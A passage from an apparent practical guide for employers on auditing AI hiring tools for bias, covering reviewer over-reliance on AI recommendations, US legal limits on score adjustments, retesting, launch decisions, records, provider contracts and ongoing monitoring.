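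Changing the model is a larger step. It could remove or reverse a gap, given how much the models that Gao and colleagues tested differed. The firm would also need a new cut-off.

### Human reviewers tend to follow the tool

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch the software's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Four of the men were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Including him hid the study's purpose and showed which participants were not paying attention.

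Each participant chose once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The severely biased AI recommended men from only one group. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often participants would pick two white men.

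| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour white men | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured each group about as often as it did. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often followed them.

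An implicit association test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. In the study described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants who took this test before making their choices chose less stereotypically overall, with shifts of about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons with participants who took it afterwards was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the article suggests when it says that bias dropped by 13%. The result also does not show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

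The experiment may overstate how closely recruiters follow a tool. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Most participants were probably not professional recruiters, although hiring experience did not noticeably change the results. Real recruiters also face consequences for a bad hire. On the other hand, they may have less than four minutes and see only the applicants the tool ranked highest.

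Since people chose fairly evenly without recommendations, a sensible precaution is to have recruiters record their own judgment before they see the tool's. They should also review a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. Wilson and colleagues did not test either measure.

### Repairs that may be unlawful

US law generally prohibits employers from closing a gap by adding points to one group's scores, though this would be the quickest way to do it. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Even if a court decided that a chatbot's rating was not a "test", treating applicants differently by race or sex could still be disparate treatment.

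Suppose 60% of men and 45% of women score at least 70 on the warehouse firm's tool, an impact ratio of 0.75. The firm could respond in several ways:

| Change | Who it applies to | Legal position in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add five points to women's scores | Women | Prohibited |
| Use a cut-off of 65 for women and 70 for men | Depends on sex | Prohibited |
| Tell the model to prefer women when scores are close | Depends on sex | Very likely unlawful |
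| Lower the cut-off to 65 | Everyone | Generally allowed |
| Stop rejecting people for career gaps | Everyone | Generally allowed, especially if the rule does not predict performance |
| Rewrite the advert around the job's actual duties | Everyone | Generally allowed |

If the lower cut-off let 72% of men and 63% of women pass, the ratio would rise to 0.88. The firm would have more people to interview, but it would judge all of them by the same standard.

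The same rules apply when the gap favours women or Black applicants, as it did in most of the experiments with newer models. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

Changing the tool for everyone is safer but still carries some risk. The internal edit moves all applicants to the same midpoint, so it is more like deleting a name than adding points, though its legal status is untested. An employer that chooses a new rule should record why the rule is better for selecting supervisors, not only that it improves the ratio. Disability is an exception, because an accommodation means treating an applicant differently.

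### Retesting the repair

A repair can close a gap between groups by making the tool worse at judging applicants, so the firm has to retest the tool for competence as well as bias.

The retest needs new résumés and applicant profiles, because the firm may have fitted the repair to the old ones. Trying many repairs on the same kind of test can also make an ineffective one appear to work. Suppose the firm tries ten wordings of an instruction, none of which changes the true gap of 4 percentage points. If it tests each on 1,000 pairs, 10% of which split, each measured gap has a standard error of about 1 point, and the smallest of the ten will be about 2.5 points on average. The wording with the smallest gap would seem better only by chance. A fresh test of that wording would probably reveal this.

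### Deciding whether to launch

The firm compares the results with the limits it set before testing. These invented examples assume a limit of 3 percentage points for gaps in who passes:

| Decision | Example result | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | The résumé scorer reliably recognizes the better applicant. In 1,000 pairs, the gap is 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to 2.0. | Uses the scorer for the tested job and monitors it |
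| Launch with limits | After repairs, the chatbot gives everyone the same facts. The gap in who it passes on is 2 points, but the interval runs from −6.5 to 10.5. | Lets the chatbot inform and interview applicants, while recruiters read the answers and decide without seeing its rating |
| Repair and retest | Second-language speakers hear 0.5 fewer of the five job facts, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. | Sends the facts to everyone, then runs new chats |
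| Do not launch | A supervisor scores 84 and a cook who added warehouse terms scores 82. The provider cannot fix it. | Keeps its current process or looks for another tool |

Limits on the tool's use have to address the part that is still uncertain. Telling recruiters to "use their judgment" while showing them the chatbot's rating would do little, given how closely study participants followed the simulated AI. A small trial in one job or site also reduces the number of people a hidden fault can harm.

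A tool that exceeds its limit may still be fairer than the firm's recruiters. If the firm has measured a 5-point gap in its recruiters' decisions and a 3.5-point gap in the tool's, refusing to launch could leave applicants worse off, and the firm could justify a limited launch while it repairs the tool. It should not raise the limit after seeing the result. The remaining gap would not be lawful just because the recruiters' gap is larger.

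A single serious fault, such as telling a pregnant applicant not to apply, should block the launch until the firm fixes it, however good the other results are.

### What to record and what to tell applicants

The audit report should let someone outside the project repeat the test and understand the decision. It should include:

- the exact configuration, the jobs and groups tested, and the limits with the date the firm set them;
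- every result with its interval, including inconclusive results and failed repairs;
- who ran the test, who paid for it and what they could not access;
- who made the launch decision, the reasons for it, and the changes that would end the approval.

Once the tool is in use, the firm also needs a record of each assessment. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping evidence about the applicant separate from authorized exceptions. If a manager waives the forklift licence, for example, the firm should record that the manager waived it, not that the applicant has one. Otherwise a later reviewer could not tell whether the tool had made a mistake.

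Besides any notice the law requires, the firm should tell applicants before the chat starts that they are talking to an AI, what it will assess and whether a person will review the result. They also need to know how to request an adjustment, switch to a person or correct a transcript. Asking for any of these should not count against them.

### What to ask of the provider

An employer cannot do much of this without the provider's help, so it should negotiate the terms before signing the contract:

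- **Testing access.** The employer and its auditor may run simulated applicants, replay conversations and publish the results.
- **Evidence.** The provider supplies its own test results for each kind of job, with the numbers of applicants behind them, instead of one pooled ratio.
- **Changes.** The provider gives, say, 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or the speech recognition, and lets the employer keep the old version while it tests the new one.
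- **Records.** The employer can export transcripts, scores, error logs and version numbers for long enough to investigate a complaint.
- **Faults.** The provider must report bias that it or another customer finds, fix it by a deadline, and let the employer switch the tool off or leave the contract if it cannot.

A small employer may not be able to get all of these terms. Notice of changes and access for testing matter most, because without them the employer cannot know whether its audit still applies to the tool. A promise by the provider to pay legal costs may also help, but it does not release the employer from its duties to applicants.

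### When to test again and what to monitor

For changes that don't need a full audit, the firm can run quick checks on a fixed set of test applications and chats. It can also keep a separate set that nobody uses for tuning.

| Change | New test |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected pay figure in an approved answer | Check the answer |
| New wording in the advert, instructions or questions | Rerun the fixed set, and investigate any shift |
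| New cut-off or pass-or-fail rule | Recalculate pass rates, and repeat the paired test near the cut-off |
| New model or speech recognition | Full test of competence, bias and conversation |
| New kind of job, language or group of applicants | Full test with new profiles |
| A scheduling chatbot starts to screen people | Full test and a new legal review |

Rerunning the fixed set every month can also catch changes the provider did not announce. Tan and colleagues recommend watching for changes in bias after launch.

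Once real applicants are using the tool, the firm should track, for each job, how many people in each group start, finish and pass. For the chatbot, it should also count repeated questions, failed calls, requests to talk to a person and unanswered requests for adjustments.

The firm should also monitor its recruiters. If they agree with the tool 98% of the time, either the tool is very good or they have stopped checking it. To find out which, the firm can give some recruiters the same applications without the tool's recommendations and compare the decisions. It can also have recruiters reassess a random sample of rejected applicants, since only that group includes people the tool wrongly turned away.

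The firm needs to decide in advance what will make it stop using the tool, and who has the authority to switch it off. A serious discriminatory remark or a run of failed adjustment requests should be enough to stop it. Recruiters must then be able to take over, and the firm should contact the applicants who may have been disadvantaged and offer them a new interview.
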